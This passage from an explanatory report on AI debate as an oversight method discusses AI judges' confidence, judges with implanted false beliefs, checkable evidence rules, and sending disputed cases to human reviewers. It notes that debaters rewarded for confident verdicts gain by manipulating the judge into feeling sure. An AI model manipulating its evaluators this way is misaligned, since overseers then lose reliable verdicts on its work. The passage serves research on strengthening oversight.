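AI judges' confidence was much less useful in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Judges with an implanted false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have discarded their correct verdicts first. In one test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62% to 28% after the debate while its average confidence stayed at 94 out of 100. Judges with no implanted belief may be better calibrated, but a developer would have to measure this before relying on their confidence.

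If training rewards only confident verdicts, a debater gains by making the judge feel sure, and consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Disagreement between repeated verdicts, or between the two orders, may be a safer reason to abstain because it doesn't depend on the judge's reported confidence, but it can't reveal systematic errors.

### Requiring evidence the judge can check

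Of these rules, verifying quotations has the strongest support from experiments with AI debaters, but only when the judge can't see the text being quoted. When the judge can see everything, the equivalent is a claim the judge can test, such as that a particular input makes a program fail.

Some debaters in the programming experiments offered such inputs voluntarily. A stricter rule would have the judge ignore any objection without one, or have a program run the input and report the result. No one has compared either version with ordinary debate. The random checks that Zhang and colleagues propose are also untested in debates. Such rules would probably work best for code and mathematics. In a dispute about whether a summary is fair, a strict rule could exclude the most important objections.

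### Sending some cases to a person

AI judges could handle most cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. A panel's disagreement is one way to identify them. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. If people had settled every disputed item correctly, errors would have fallen from about 280 to 29, but people would have had to review about two thirds of the items.

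Another way is to use a single judge's confidence. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Trust or Escalate (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) does this with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers how often the AI judge agrees with people, so it doesn't protect against errors that people share.

Neither method finds mistakes that the AI judges make confidently and unanimously. To catch these, a developer could also have people judge a random sample of cases. If a judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, and that kind makes up 2% of cases, a sample of 500 should contain about ten of them. At $4.50 a verdict, the sample would cost $2,250. The reviewers would still have to recognise the error, which might take a critic's help and more time than an ordinary verdict allows.

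A small number of human labels can help correct an AI judge's statistics, but the benefit is limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

People who review only the doubtful cases will mostly see hard ones. AISI asks whether giving them longer to think would improve their verdicts enough to make up for having fewer of them, and whether they can learn how to divide their time. In theory, they should decide quickly when a case is very easy or so hard that more thought won't settle it. A quick decision on a very hard case could be to leave the answer out of the training data, so that the model earns no reward for a guess.
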